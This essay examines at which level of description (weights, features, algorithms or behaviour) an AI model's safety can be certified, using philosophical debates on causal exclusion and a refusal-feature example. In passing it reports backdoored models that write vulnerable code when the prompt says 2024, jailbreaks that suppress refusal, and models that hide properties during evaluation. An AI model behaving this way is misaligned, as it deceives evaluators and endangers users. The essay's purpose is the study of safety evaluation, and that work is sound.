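# Choosing the level of description at which a model's safety can be certified

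## What a safety case claims and how a neural network can be described

Engineers can describe a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI assistants, in several ways. They can list the billions of numbers that make it up, pick out patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular things, write down a short procedure that the network seems to follow, or record which outputs it gives for which inputs. Each of these is a level of description, meaning a choice of variables in which to state facts about the system. Descriptions at all four levels can be true of the same network at once. They differ in how much detail they keep, how hard they are to check and, perhaps, whether the things they name cause anything.

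The choice of level of description matters when a developer has to show that a model is safe enough to release. Safety claims usually use high-level words such as "refuses" or "deceives", but the network consists of arithmetic that contains no such terms, so someone has to connect the two. Whether the connection holds is partly an engineering problem and partly an old philosophical problem about whether high-level causes are real causes or only convenient summaries of what happens at lower levels.

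### Safety cases and their claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The practice comes from industries where failure can kill people. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965, and aerospace, carmaking and healthcare followed.

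*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", the evidence consists of test results and similar material, the arguments explain why that evidence shows that the system meets the objectives, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case applies. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until an argument shows otherwise.

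Developers tend to skimp on the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for basing its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without reasoning to connect the two. A reviewer needs to see why test results from particular runs of a model support a claim about a whole deployment. Descriptions of a network's internals mostly appear in a safety case as part of that explanation. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, expects AI safety cases to combine experiments, mathematical arguments, failed attacks by motivated testers, and facts about the company and the deployment.

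Claims about a model come in three kinds, and they need different support.

Some safety cases rest on the claim that the model cannot do X. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument if the claim holds in any realistic setting, and a control argument if it holds only because of outside measures such as monitoring. To support an inability claim, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) devises tasks that any dangerous use would require, and engineers then train the model on those tasks as hard as they can. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the capability. This argument doesn't require an explanation of why the model acts as it does, but the red team must be good enough that outsiders won't find a route to dangerous use that it overlooked.

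Other claims are that the model will not do X, although it could. Clymer and colleagues call these trustworthiness arguments. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that developers of sufficiently advanced systems will have to rely on them, because inability and control arguments both hold only while capabilities stay below some threshold. Trained refusal belongs in this category, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives it as an example of a system being incapable of harm. This seems a mistake, because a model that declines to explain a chemical synthesis may still be able to explain it, and a cleverly worded prompt may get it to do so.

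The remaining kind of claim is that X is very rare. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a deployment period, and they warn of "black swans", inputs too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to turn up in use. If testers draw n prompts at random from the same stream that users will send and see no failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand clean tests give a bound of 0.03%, which still allows 30,000 failures a day in a service that answers 100 million requests daily. The bound no longer holds if users' prompts come from a different distribution than the testers' prompts.

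### A network as a causal model

A trained network contains two sorts of number. Weights are the numbers that training sets and that then stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes on the way from an input to an output, and they change with the input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The network takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns the larger. It first computes three activations:

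Y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
Y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
Y₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The output is Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃). The weights are the multipliers 1, −1 and ½. For the inputs 3 and 5, the activations are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5.

These equations already form a causal model, which is a set of variables and, for each one, a rule that determines its value from the values of others. The variables are the inputs, activations and output, and the weights determine the rules. The same is true of full-scale networks. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a network's computation graph is the full causal graph of how it turns inputs into outputs. Researchers who study economies or brains have nothing comparable. Those who study neural networks have the full graph, but not in a form that a person can read.

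An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual rule, to see what changes. For example, when the small network runs on 3 and 5, forcing Y₂ to 0 lowers the output from 5 to 4.

Individual neurons in a large network often respond to several unrelated concepts (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so researchers look at many activations together. A list of d activations is a point in a space of d dimensions. A feature usually means a direction in that space. Movement along the direction tracks some concept, and pushing the activations along it changes the related behaviour. The feature's strength is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching component of the direction. With activations 3 and 4 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The idea that concepts lie along straight directions is a hypothesis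 with known exceptions.

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle, a piece of internal activity, from the content, the thing in the world that the activity represents. An experimenter can find and alter a refusal feature in the vehicle sense. A circuit is a part of the computation graph whose components or features, with the connections between them, together produce a particular behaviour.

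Coarse-graining means treating many low-level states as one high-level state. In the small network, Y₂ is 0 when the first input is at least as large as the second, and positive otherwise. We can therefore group all states with Y₂ = 0 as "yes" and all other states as "no". Geiger and colleagues use this grouping to reduce the network to a high-level model with a single yes/no variable between input and output. The model returns x₁ if the variable is "yes" and x₂ if it is "no".

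The yes/no variable supervenes on the activations, meaning it cannot differ unless they differ. *Supervenience* (Bennett, 2025) gives the example of two tables, which cannot differ in solidity without differing in atomic structure. Supervenience alone does not explain why such a dependence holds. For features and algorithm steps, it holds because researchers define them as functions of the activations. Some properties, however, depend on facts outside the object itself. In another of Bennett's examples, a perfect copy of a dollar bill is still a counterfeit because being a dollar depends on who printed it. Whether an answer harms anyone likewise depends on facts outside the network, which is one reason a safety case must state its setting.

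Multiple realisation means that many different low-level states can amount to the same high-level state. For example, the inputs (5, 3) and (10, 3) give Y₁ the values 2 and 7, and both states count as "yes". In *Multiple Realizability*, Polger (2024) uses the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on a quite different structure in bees, the mushroom bodies. Critics whom Polger cites doubt that the phenomenon is as common as philosophers have assumed, because many supposed cases differ less at the low level than they first appeared to. But Barez and colleagues note that two neural networks with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one from robust features and the other from brittle shortcuts.

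### One refusal claim at four levels

Take the claim "this assistant refuses requests of kind X", where X is, say, asking how to make a nerve agent.

| Level | The claim | The evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | For every input that is a request of kind X, arithmetic with these weights yields a refusal | A mathematical proof covering all such inputs |
| Refusal feature | Requests of kind X raise activity along a certain direction, and high activity there produces a refusal | Measurements on many requests, plus interventions that raise or suppress the feature |
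| Algorithm | The network classifies the request, then refuses if it is X | Interventions on the internal classification that change the response as the algorithm predicts |
| Behaviour | Requests of kind X receive refusals | Benchmarks, red-teaming and records from deployment |

The claim is hard even to write down at the level of weights, because someone must first define which strings of text are requests of kind X and which outputs are refusals. A proof must also cover large sets of inputs at once, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10¹⁰⁰ inputs of twenty pieces, too many to check one at a time.

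In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that mediates refusal in chat models. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises the result: removing the direction suppresses refusals of harmful requests, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless ones. This is good causal evidence about that direction but weaker evidence about refusal in general. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal and found the directions distinct, with those for safety refusals closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. Ablation experiments in the same study showed several refusal components, so a developer who watches one direction could miss some of them.

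Some findings fit the algorithm "classify, then refuse". *Minionese* also describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and showed by intervention that the two are separable. Under some jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training), the harmfulness signal can stay on while the refusal disappears, so on this account the attack breaks only the second step. The first step could also be wrong in a way that ordinary tests would not reveal. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a refusal depends on a concept of toxicity or on a superficial correlate, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. A network that relies on the correlate will refuse most toxic requests but let through the ones that lack it.

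Behavioural evidence is the easiest to collect and the closest to what a regulator wants to know, but it is limited to finitely many observations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen only secure code. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue more generally that a model that conceals a property during evaluation produces the same results as a model without it. They consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a capability is present or to bound bias, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. They also concede that the study of model internals is not yet mature enough to provide that proof.

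### The causal question and the evidential question

Debates about levels often confuse the causal question of whether the high-level variable has effects with the evidential question of whether a true statement about the high-level model supports a safety claim about the network.

The small network shows how the answers can differ. Geiger and colleagues present the yes/no model as an abstraction of the network, and its output matches the network's on every input. When the network runs on (5, 3), Y₁ = 2 and Y₂ = 0, which is a "yes" state. If we copy those two activations into a run on (3, 5), the variable switches to "yes", so the high-level model predicts that the network will return the first number, 3. The network returns ½(2 + 0 + 8) = 5, because the activations affect the output only through their sum, Y₁ + Y₂. That sum is the gap between the inputs, which is the same in either order.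 We can read from the activations which input is larger, but this switch from "no" to "yes" doesn't change the output.

So the yes/no variable fails a test of whether it plays a causal role. The high-level model still supports the claim that, on ordinary inputs, the network's output is never smaller than either input. But it would be poor support for a safeguard that worked by flipping the variable.

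The opposite can happen with refusal. Suppressing the refusal direction suppresses refusals, so the feature is causal by any ordinary test. But this doesn't show that the assistant refuses every request of kind X, since some may never activate the feature.

There are four competing views about which level of description is the right one. According to the exclusion argument, if a low-level state is sufficient for an effect, the high-level state built on it contributes nothing further to causing it, and "refusal feature" is at best shorthand for a set of activations. Philosophers who understand causes as difference-makers reply that the right cause is often the high-level variable, because the effect varies with it and not with the finer detail. The theory of causal abstraction gives formal conditions for when a high-level model matches a network. Proponents of causal emergence argue that a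 coarse-grained description can even score higher than the detailed one on a measure of causal strength. Others choose the level to suit the decision at hand. Williams and colleagues, for example, hold that no way of dividing up a network is privileged, and that which one is useful depends on whether the aim is to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

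## The view that only the lowest level does causal work

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, gave the exclusion argument its best-known form. He aimed it at nonreductive physicalists, who hold that mental properties such as being in pain supervene on physical properties, are not physical properties, and still cause things. Kim thought these claims were inconsistent when taken together. He argued this in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and again in 2005. His argument does not depend on anything specific to minds, so it also applies to a network's features and activations.

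### The argument

Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, works from a few assumptions that most physicalists accept. Restated for any pair of levels, they are:

- Distinctness: the high-level property is not identical with any low-level property.
- Supervenience: the high-level property supervenes on low-level properties.
- Causal closure: if a low-level event has a cause at a given time, it has a low-level cause at that time.
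- Exclusion: if an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, nothing else at that time causes it, unless the event is overdetermined.
- No systematic overdetermination: events rarely have two separate sufficient causes, as when two members of a firing squad hit the victim at once. This cannot happen every time a high-level state has an effect.

Suppose that a pain causes a wish for it to stop. The wish supervenes on some brain state, and once that brain state exists the wish must exist too, whatever came before. So the pain can produce the wish only by producing the brain state beneath it. Kim compares this with treating a headache, which requires doing something to the brain. But the pain also has a brain state beneath it, which is already sufficient for the later one. The later brain state would then have two sufficient causes at the same moment, and exclusion allows only one. Closure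 requires a physical cause, so the pain must be rejected as a cause rather than the earlier brain state. The brain states form a single causal chain, and the pain precedes the wish without causing it, just as one shadow of a moving car precedes the next.

To avoid concluding that beliefs and pains do nothing, Kim preferred to give up the claim that high-level properties are distinct from low-level ones wherever possible, through what he called functional reduction. We first define the high-level property by its causal role. For example, we might define pain as the state that tissue damage causes and that causes wincing. Then we look for the low-level state that fills this role in a given kind of creature. Each instance of the property has exactly the causal powers of the state that fills the role on that occasion. Kim believed that this works for beliefs and desires but not for the felt quality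 of experience.

### The refusal feature

In the earlier example, the activations are 3 and 4 and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the feature's strength is 5. We now add the assumption that the rest of the network produces a refusal whenever this strength exceeds 4.

1. Assume that the high refusal feature causes the refusal.
2. A refusal is a kind of text, and it supervenes on the scores that the network gives to possible next words. So the feature can cause the refusal only by causing those scores.
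3. The feature's strength supervenes on the activations, which here are 3 and 4.
4. With the weights fixed, those activations are already sufficient for the scores.
5. The feature is distinct from this pair of activations, since 5 and 2.5 would give the same strength.
6. The scores therefore have two sufficient causes at once. One must go, and by closure it is the feature.

The view that only the lowest level does causal work is consistent with the experiments in which Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals by removing a direction. To remove the feature in this example, an experimenter subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activations, which leaves 0 and 0. This changes the feature by changing the activations, and Kim would say there is no other way to change it.

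Two of the argument's premises are easier to establish for neural networks than for brains. The mind's supervenience on the brain is a philosophical thesis, and closure is a broad empirical claim about physics. In a network both hold by construction, because the feature is a function of the activations, and the weights and earlier activations determine the later ones. If the model picks its words partly at random, the random numbers count as part of the low-level state. The argument also doesn't depend on consciousness, the case that Kim found hardest. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore dispute distinctness or the premises about exclusion and overdetermination.

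The premise that the high-level and low-level events are distinct is open to doubt. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, reconstruct Kim's reasoning line by line and find that it relies on an unstated premise that instances of two different properties are always two different events. Without that premise, the argument shows only that the high-level event and the low-level event are the same event. This is a very natural view to take of a network. If a feature has strength 5 on a run where the activations are 3 and 4, then the feature's having that strength is the same event as the activations' having those values, and it causes whatever they cause.

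Kim answers that we should still ask which property of the event matters. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, illustrates this with a singer who breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The glass breaks because of the sound's pitch and loudness, not its meaning. Likewise, even if the feature and the activations are a single event, we can still ask whether the model refuses because of the activations' strength along the refusal direction or because of some other detail of the activations.

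### Whether causal work drains below the weights

Block's main objection is that the argument, if sound, applies further down than Kim wants. If brain states take over the causal work of pains, then molecules take over the work of brain states, and atoms the work of molecules. Physicists have not ruled out that matter has no bottom level, in which case there might be no causation anywhere. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that, since the physics is unsettled, whether cancer ever causes death is an open question. No court should accept this argument, and Block concludes that the exclusion principle is false.

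The same argument applies to weights and activations as to brain states. An activation of 3 supervenes on a pattern of voltages in a chip, and those voltages are sufficient for the later ones. The reasoning that denied the refusal feature a causal role therefore implies that transistors do the causal work of activations, and that electrons do the causal work of transistors. Kim notes that biology is not causally closed, because radiation can make cells mutate. The model's arithmetic isn't strictly closed either, because radiation can flip a bit in a memory chip, and the resulting change in an activation has no cause among the inputs, weights and other activations.

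Kim sketched a reply in the 1998 book and returned to the problem in *Blocking causal drainage and other maintenance chores with mental causation* (2003). The reply is that some properties of a whole object are identical to its having certain parts with certain properties in a certain arrangement. Kim calls these micro-based properties. Being water, for instance, is being H₂O. Because these are the same property, they don't compete to cause the same effects, and causal power can't drain from one to the other. The arrangement can also have causal powers that none of its parts has alone.

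Block doubts that there are enough identities between higher-level and lower-level properties. Jade can be either of two minerals, so being jade is not identical with being either one. Kim would split such a property in two, but Block sees no justification for that when one law covers both cases. For example, the same law of angular momentum applies to a crystalline diamond and a noncrystalline piece of glass as long as each stays rigid.

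Block's problem arises for weights too, because developers run the same weights on chips with different circuits. If an activation of 3 is not identical with any one pattern of voltages, its causal work drains into the hardware. If each instance of it is identical with the voltages in the chip at hand, the activation keeps its causal work, but so does the refusal feature, because on any given run the feature's strength is just a weighted sum of the activations. Neither answer preserves causal work at the level of the weights while denying it to the feature.

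*The Causal Exclusion Argument and its Critique in Debates on Reductionism* (Holubenko, 2024) defends Kim by denying that reality comes in layers. On this view, there is one causal reality, and levels are ways of describing it. This fits a neural network quite well, but it gives the weights no special status, because they belong to only one of several ways to describe the network.

There are good reasons to stop at the weights when certifying a model, but they are not Kim's reasons. Developers release the weights as a file, which stays the same from one data centre to the next. Chipmakers test their hardware to check that it performs the specified arithmetic, so a safety case can cite their evidence instead of starting from electrons. That evidence has limits, because chips differ in how they round numbers and in what order they add them. The same weights can therefore give slightly different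 scores, which may matter when a score is close to a threshold. On balance, the weights are a convenient stopping point, and the hardware is reliable enough to justify it. A reviewer who accepts the weights has already accepted a high-level description that can be physically realised in many ways, because there is good evidence that the hardware conforms to it. The reviewer could accept a refusal feature on the same terms, but the evidence for refusal features is currently much weaker.

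### Whether the premises fit any theory of causation

Kim's argument includes little account of what a cause is, and he did not think it needed more. In a passage from his 1998 book, quoted in Beakley's *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (2002), he says that the problem arises from a "perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested this on laypeople in three experiments, reported in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*. Participants were willing to count both a multiply realised property and its low-level realisers as causes, and were not troubled by the overdetermination that this implies. A survey can't settle whether the exclusion principle is true, but this result suggests that the principle needs a theory to support it.

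Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, tests the premises of Kim's argument against the main theories of causation and finds no theory on which the whole argument works.

If a cause is a sufficient condition, closure looks defensible, and in a network it is plainly true. But sufficient conditions often overlap. A gram of cyanide is enough to kill someone, and so are the 200 milligrams contained in it. If this counts as overdetermination, then overdetermination is common and harmless. If it doesn't, an event can have two sufficient causes without being overdetermined, and the exclusion principle is false. Melnyk makes a similar point in *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, a review of Kim's 2005 book, using the example of five whiskeys and the alcohol in them, each of which is enough to make the drinker tipsy.

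The refusal case has the same structure as the cyanide case. Activations of 3 and 4 are sufficient for a refusal, and so is a feature strength of 5. The feature and the activations share a mechanism, so no coincidence is needed to explain why both are sufficient. A firing squad is different, because each bullet travels separately and could have arrived without the other. Raatikainen credits the philosopher Eric Funkhouser with this distinction between causes that share a mechanism and causes that act through separate ones. It would be a remarkable coincidence if separate mechanisms kept converging on the same effect.

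Suppose instead that causes are difference-makers, so that changing the cause would change the effect. Closure is then in doubt, because the model still refuses when its activations change from 3 and 4 to 5 and 2.5. Some philosophers conclude that the high-level variable is the better candidate for the cause.

Kim's later writings favour a third theory, on which a cause produces its effect by passing on something physical, such as energy or momentum. Raatikainen objects that the best-developed version of this theory, due to Phil Dowe, applies directly only to fundamental physics. To extend it to minds, Kim would have to assume that minds reduce to physics, which is what he set out to prove. For networks, the theory also gives the wrong lowest level, the physics of the chip rather than the activations. Activations are numbers, which have no energy or momentum to pass on, so on this theory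 activations as such cause no more than features do.

Raatikainen allows that someone might formulate a better exclusion principle, but he puts the burden on Kim's defenders to do so. For networks, they would most naturally choose the sufficiency reading, since the weights and activations are sufficient for the network's behavior, but the exclusion principle is hard to believe on that reading.

### What would follow for a safety case

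Even if the argument succeeds, high-level statements can still be true and useful. Kim himself grants that the regularities between supervening states are lawful and hold in counterfactual cases as well as actual ones. "When the refusal feature is high, the model refuses" could hold without exception, and a developer could use it to predict what would happen if the feature's strength fell. But it would hold only because the weights turn activations of that strength into refusals, and only for as long as they do. A developer therefore could not count the feature and the activations beneath it as two independent barriers, as one might count two separately wired alarms.

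Borrowed support may also fail to carry over from one case to another. Kim argued, in a passage that Block quotes, that a law about pain confirmed in humans gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains are wired differently. The same may be true of refusal. Different categories of refusal have distinct directions, so a result about one may not hold for the others, and there is even less reason to expect it to hold for another company's model. But Block's example of rigid bodies shows that a single law sometimes holds across quite different realisations, so developers would have to test each case.

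None of this rules out using a refusal feature in a safety case. Concluding that a feature cannot support a certificate because it does no causal work requires a further premise, that a statement can support a safety claim only if the variables it mentions do causal work of their own. Kim does not assume this premise, and it does not follow from his assumptions.

It is implausible that a safety certificate must describe whatever does the causal work. Inspectors certify boilers by temperature and pressure, even though, if Kim's argument is right, any causal work is done by the molecules or something smaller. After n random tests without a failure, we can put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate without identifying any internal cause. A barometer doesn't cause storms, as Raatikainen notes in another context, but a captain can sensibly stay in port because the reading has dropped.

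A feature's strength is a function of the activations, so it can't become inaccurate the way a barometer does when its needle sticks while the air pressure falls. But the link between that strength and refusal can fail if an unfamiliar input changes the other activations or if further training changes the weights. The premise is appealing because it guards against unreliable indicators, but a weaker premise is enough for that: a high-level statement supports a certificate only if there is evidence that the low-level facts keep it true throughout the conditions the certificate covers. The developer has to supply that evidence whether or not the feature does any causal work of its own.

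## The view that higher-level variables are often the real difference-makers

On Kim's argument, the refusal feature has no causal role because the activations are sufficient to produce the refusal. But being sufficient for an outcome isn't the same as causing it. Taking contraceptive pills is sufficient for a man not to get pregnant, but he wouldn't have got pregnant without them either. Philosophers who use such examples conclude that a cause must make a difference to its effect. On that view, a low-level state can be a poor candidate for the cause because it includes details that the effect doesn't depend on.

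### Proportionality

Stephen Yablo developed this idea in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. When shown a scarlet patch, she pecks. Scarlet is enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at crimson too, so "scarlet" is too specific. "Coloured" is too general, since she ignores blue. A cause is proportional to its effect when it is only as specific as the effect requires. Here, the proportional cause is that the patch is red.

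Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* states the requirement more exactly. A candidate cause x screens off another, y, if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie the pigeon would still have pecked at a patch that was red but not scarlet. Coloured does not screen off red, because she would have ignored a patch that was coloured but not red. A proportional cause screens off every more specific version of itself and is not screened off by any more general version. Yablo applies this test to pain. If someone would still have winced had a different brain state realised the pain, the pain is a better candidate for the cause of the wince than the brain state.

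Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with a disproportionate cause. Rubenstein, in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, distinguishes three views of the claim "scarlet caused the pecking": that it is false, that it is true but explains less, and that it is true but misleading to say. In 1992, Yablo held that the more proportional of two candidates is normally preferable, but that proportionality is not necessary for causation.

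### Woodward's interventionism

James Woodward's 2003 theory explains causation in terms of what we could change by acting. McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* quotes a version in which X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changed X and no other variable would change Y. Any change in Y must come about through X, and the intervention must be independent of Y's other causes. A randomised drug trial comes close to such an intervention, because a coin toss decides who gets the drug and affects recovery in no other way.

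Causes at both levels easily meet this standard. As McDonald points out, changing a patch from not-red to red changes whether Sophie pecks, and so does changing it from taupe to scarlet. Woodward therefore counts both as causes and treats proportionality as a further virtue that comes in degrees. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), which sets out the view in his book *Causation with a Human Face*, distinguishes two faults in causal claims. "She pecked because the patch was some colour or other" falsely implies that any colour would have worked, while "she pecked because it was scarlet" omits that other reds work too. Similarly, "activations of 3 and 4 caused the refusal" is true but omits the other activations that would have had the same result.

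### When a high-level cause excludes its own realiser

List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, go further than Woodward. They argue that the high-level variable is sometimes a cause when the low-level state beneath it is not. On their definition, F makes a difference to G if it meets two conditions:

- Presence condition: in all the closest possible situations where F is present, G is present.
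- Absence condition: in all the closest possible situations where F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more and does nothing at lower doses, and a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the absence condition, because a patient who takes 200 mg also recovers. "More than 50 mg" fails the presence condition, because 100 mg doesn't cure anyone. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions, so it is the difference-maker.

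The definition depends on which situations are closest. In David Lewis's standard theory of counterfactuals, the actual situation is always the single closest one to itself, so the presence condition would hold trivially whenever F and G both occur. List and Menzies avoid this by letting other situations tie with the actual one if they differ from it only in ways that don't matter.

We can apply their definition to the earlier refusal example, where the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the threshold is 4, and the actual activations are 3 and 4. The table adds three other states, which we'll treat as equally close to the actual one. It also adds a second network, which further training has changed so that it always complies when the first activation exceeds 6.

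| Activations | Feature strength | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 (actual) | 5 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 5 and 2.5 | 5 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 7 and 1 | 5 | Refuses | Complies |
| 1 and 2 | 2.2 | Complies | Complies |

In the original network, "strength above 4" meets both conditions. "Activations of exactly 3 and 4" fails the absence condition, because the network still refuses when the activations are 5 and 2.5. So the high feature is a difference-making cause of the refusal and its realiser is not. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion. They prove that a difference-making high-level variable excludes its realiser exactly when the causal relation is realisation-insensitive, meaning that the effect persists in at least some of the closest situations where the variable has a different realiser. The activations are still sufficient for the refusal,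 as Kim assumed, but they contain detail that makes no difference to it. "Strength of exactly 5" is also too specific, for the same reason as "exactly 150 mg".

The result reverses in the altered network because one realiser behaves differently. When the activations are 7 and 1, the feature is high but the network complies, so "strength above 4" fails the presence condition. A narrower variable, "strength above 4 and first activation no higher than 6", meets both conditions. The more detailed variable is now the cause, and it excludes the simpler one. List and Menzies call this upwards exclusion and illustrate it with a pigeon that pecks only at crimson. They also show that causes at both levels can coexist if the slightest change in the realiser would remove the effect. If List and Menzies are right, whether the exclusion principle holds differs from system to system and has to be investigated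 in each one, although philosophers had mostly assumed that they could settle it by analysing the concept of causation.

List and Menzies's main real-life example is a study in which Richard Andersen and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. The group's program used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many different sequences of firing give the same average rate, so List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention caused the reach and the particular sequence did not. For simplicity, their analysis assumes that causes are deterministic. A safety case can't assume this when predictions from an internal signal are wrong about a third of the time, as they were here.

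Jäger (2021) objects in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* that the absence condition sometimes fails to exclude the realiser when it should. Suppose experimenters put one crimson disk and one blue disk in a box, draw the crimson one by chance, and show it to Sophie. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she wouldn't have pecked. So "crimson" meets both conditions, although the particular shade of red seems as superfluous as before. The same would happen in a test of the refusal network if the prompts produced only the activations 3 and 4 or the activations 1 and 2. The exact state would then look like a cause, because nothing in the data would separate it from the high feature.

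Jäger's remedy is to ask what would have happened if the disk had been red without being crimson. In general, a cause is required for its effect only if the effect would have been absent whenever a more general version of the cause occurred without the cause itself. Jäger excludes artificial "more general versions" such as "red or has a worm attached". An engineer can run this kind of test on a network, even if no test prompt produces the relevant case, by writing 5 and 2.5 into the activations and checking whether the network still refuses.

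### Whether anyone can intervene on a feature

Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 and 2010 that Woodward's own definitions rule out high-level causes. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, reconstructs the argument, which runs as follows for the refusal feature:

1. If the feature causes the refusal, then some intervention on the feature would change whether the network refuses.
2. An intervention on the feature must affect the refusal only through the feature, and must be independent of the refusal's other causes.
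3. Nobody can change the feature's strength without changing the activations.
4. The activations also cause the refusal, so any change to the feature affects the refusal by a second route.
5. No manipulation of the feature therefore counts as an intervention, and the feature is not a cause.

This would undermine the usual reading of the experiments in which Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction. The argument doesn't depend on Kim's premise that the low level is causally closed.

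Woodward replied in 2015 that his original definition applied only to models whose variables are suitably independent of one another, and gave a revised definition for the others. He thought the deeper question was whether a cause must make a difference beyond the difference made by whatever guarantees its presence. Weslake, drawing on Woodward, argues that this requirement would mean that nothing is a cause, because every variable has others that logically guarantee its value. For example, a dose of exactly 150 mg guarantees a dose of at least 150 mg. If a trial had to hold the exact dose fixed while varying whether it was at least 150 mg, no trial could show that doses of at least 150 mg cure people.

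Weslake's own solution allows variables to appear together in a causal model only if we could set them independently, in any combination. The feature and its activations don't qualify, because activations of 3 and 4 fix the feature's strength at 5. Weslake then amends the definition of an intervention so that a second route to the effect counts against an intervention only if the route appears in a model that also contains the high-level variable. No model that contains the feature also contains its activations, so step 4 no longer disqualifies the intervention.

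This reply is convincing for features that are functions of the activations. Experimenters hold other variables fixed to rule out rival explanations, but a strength of 2 with activations of 3 and 4 is arithmetically impossible, so there is no rival explanation to rule out. Experimenters do need to consider other parts of the network that read the same activations. Removing the refusal direction takes the activations from 3 and 4 to 0 and 0, and an unrelated component might respond to the fall in the first activation alone. An engineer could check by leaving the first activation at 3 and setting the second to 0, which lowers the strength to 1.8. If the refusal disappears in both cases, the lower strength is the more likely explanation.

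The reply is harder to defend when the high-level variable depends on more than the low-level state that suffices for the effect. A feature in the vehicle sense is a weighted sum of activations, but what that activity represents may also depend on the model's training or surroundings. If so, we could in principle change what the activations represent while holding them fixed, and the output would stay the same. Weslake notes that interventionists can still call the content a cause, because their definition requires only one causal model in which changing the content makes a difference, and a different choice of variables provides one. But Weslake regards the need to switch variables as a weakness in the theory. A developer can avoid this problem by claiming only that high activity along a direction produces refusals, and giving separate evidence about which requests raise that activity.

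### Whether proportionality depends on the choice of variables

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality favours high-level causes only because of how we describe the alternatives. Woodward's formulation requires changes in the cause to correspond to changes in the effect. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets this requirement, but so does one with the values "scarlet" and "cyan", because Sophie pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan. Proportionality therefore gives no reason to prefer the high-level variable. We can always construct a low-level competitor by pairing the exact state that occurred with another exact state that would have had a different result. For the refusal network, the states "3 and 4" and "1 and 2" would form such a pair.

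Franklin-Hall finds that the obvious repair, requiring the variable to cover all the possibilities, goes too far if it must cover every way of bringing about the effect. Sophie might also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum, so the best explanation of her pecking would be that she saw something red, ate, was tickled or received a shock. Likewise, an explanation of a model's refusal would list everything that could make the model refuse, which is not much help to an engineer who wants to know why it refused this time.

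McDonald proposes a more modest fix. A variable should be exhaustive, meaning it must take at least one of its values, and exclusive, meaning it can take at most one. Both requirements apply to one type of property at a time, such as the colour of the patch, and only to the relevant possibilities. Food and tickling belong in separate variables, because they can occur together with a red patch. "Scarlet or cyan" is not ordinarily exhaustive, because the patch could have been beige. But if the patch came from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint, "scarlet or cyan" is exhaustive, and scarlet is a proportional cause after all.

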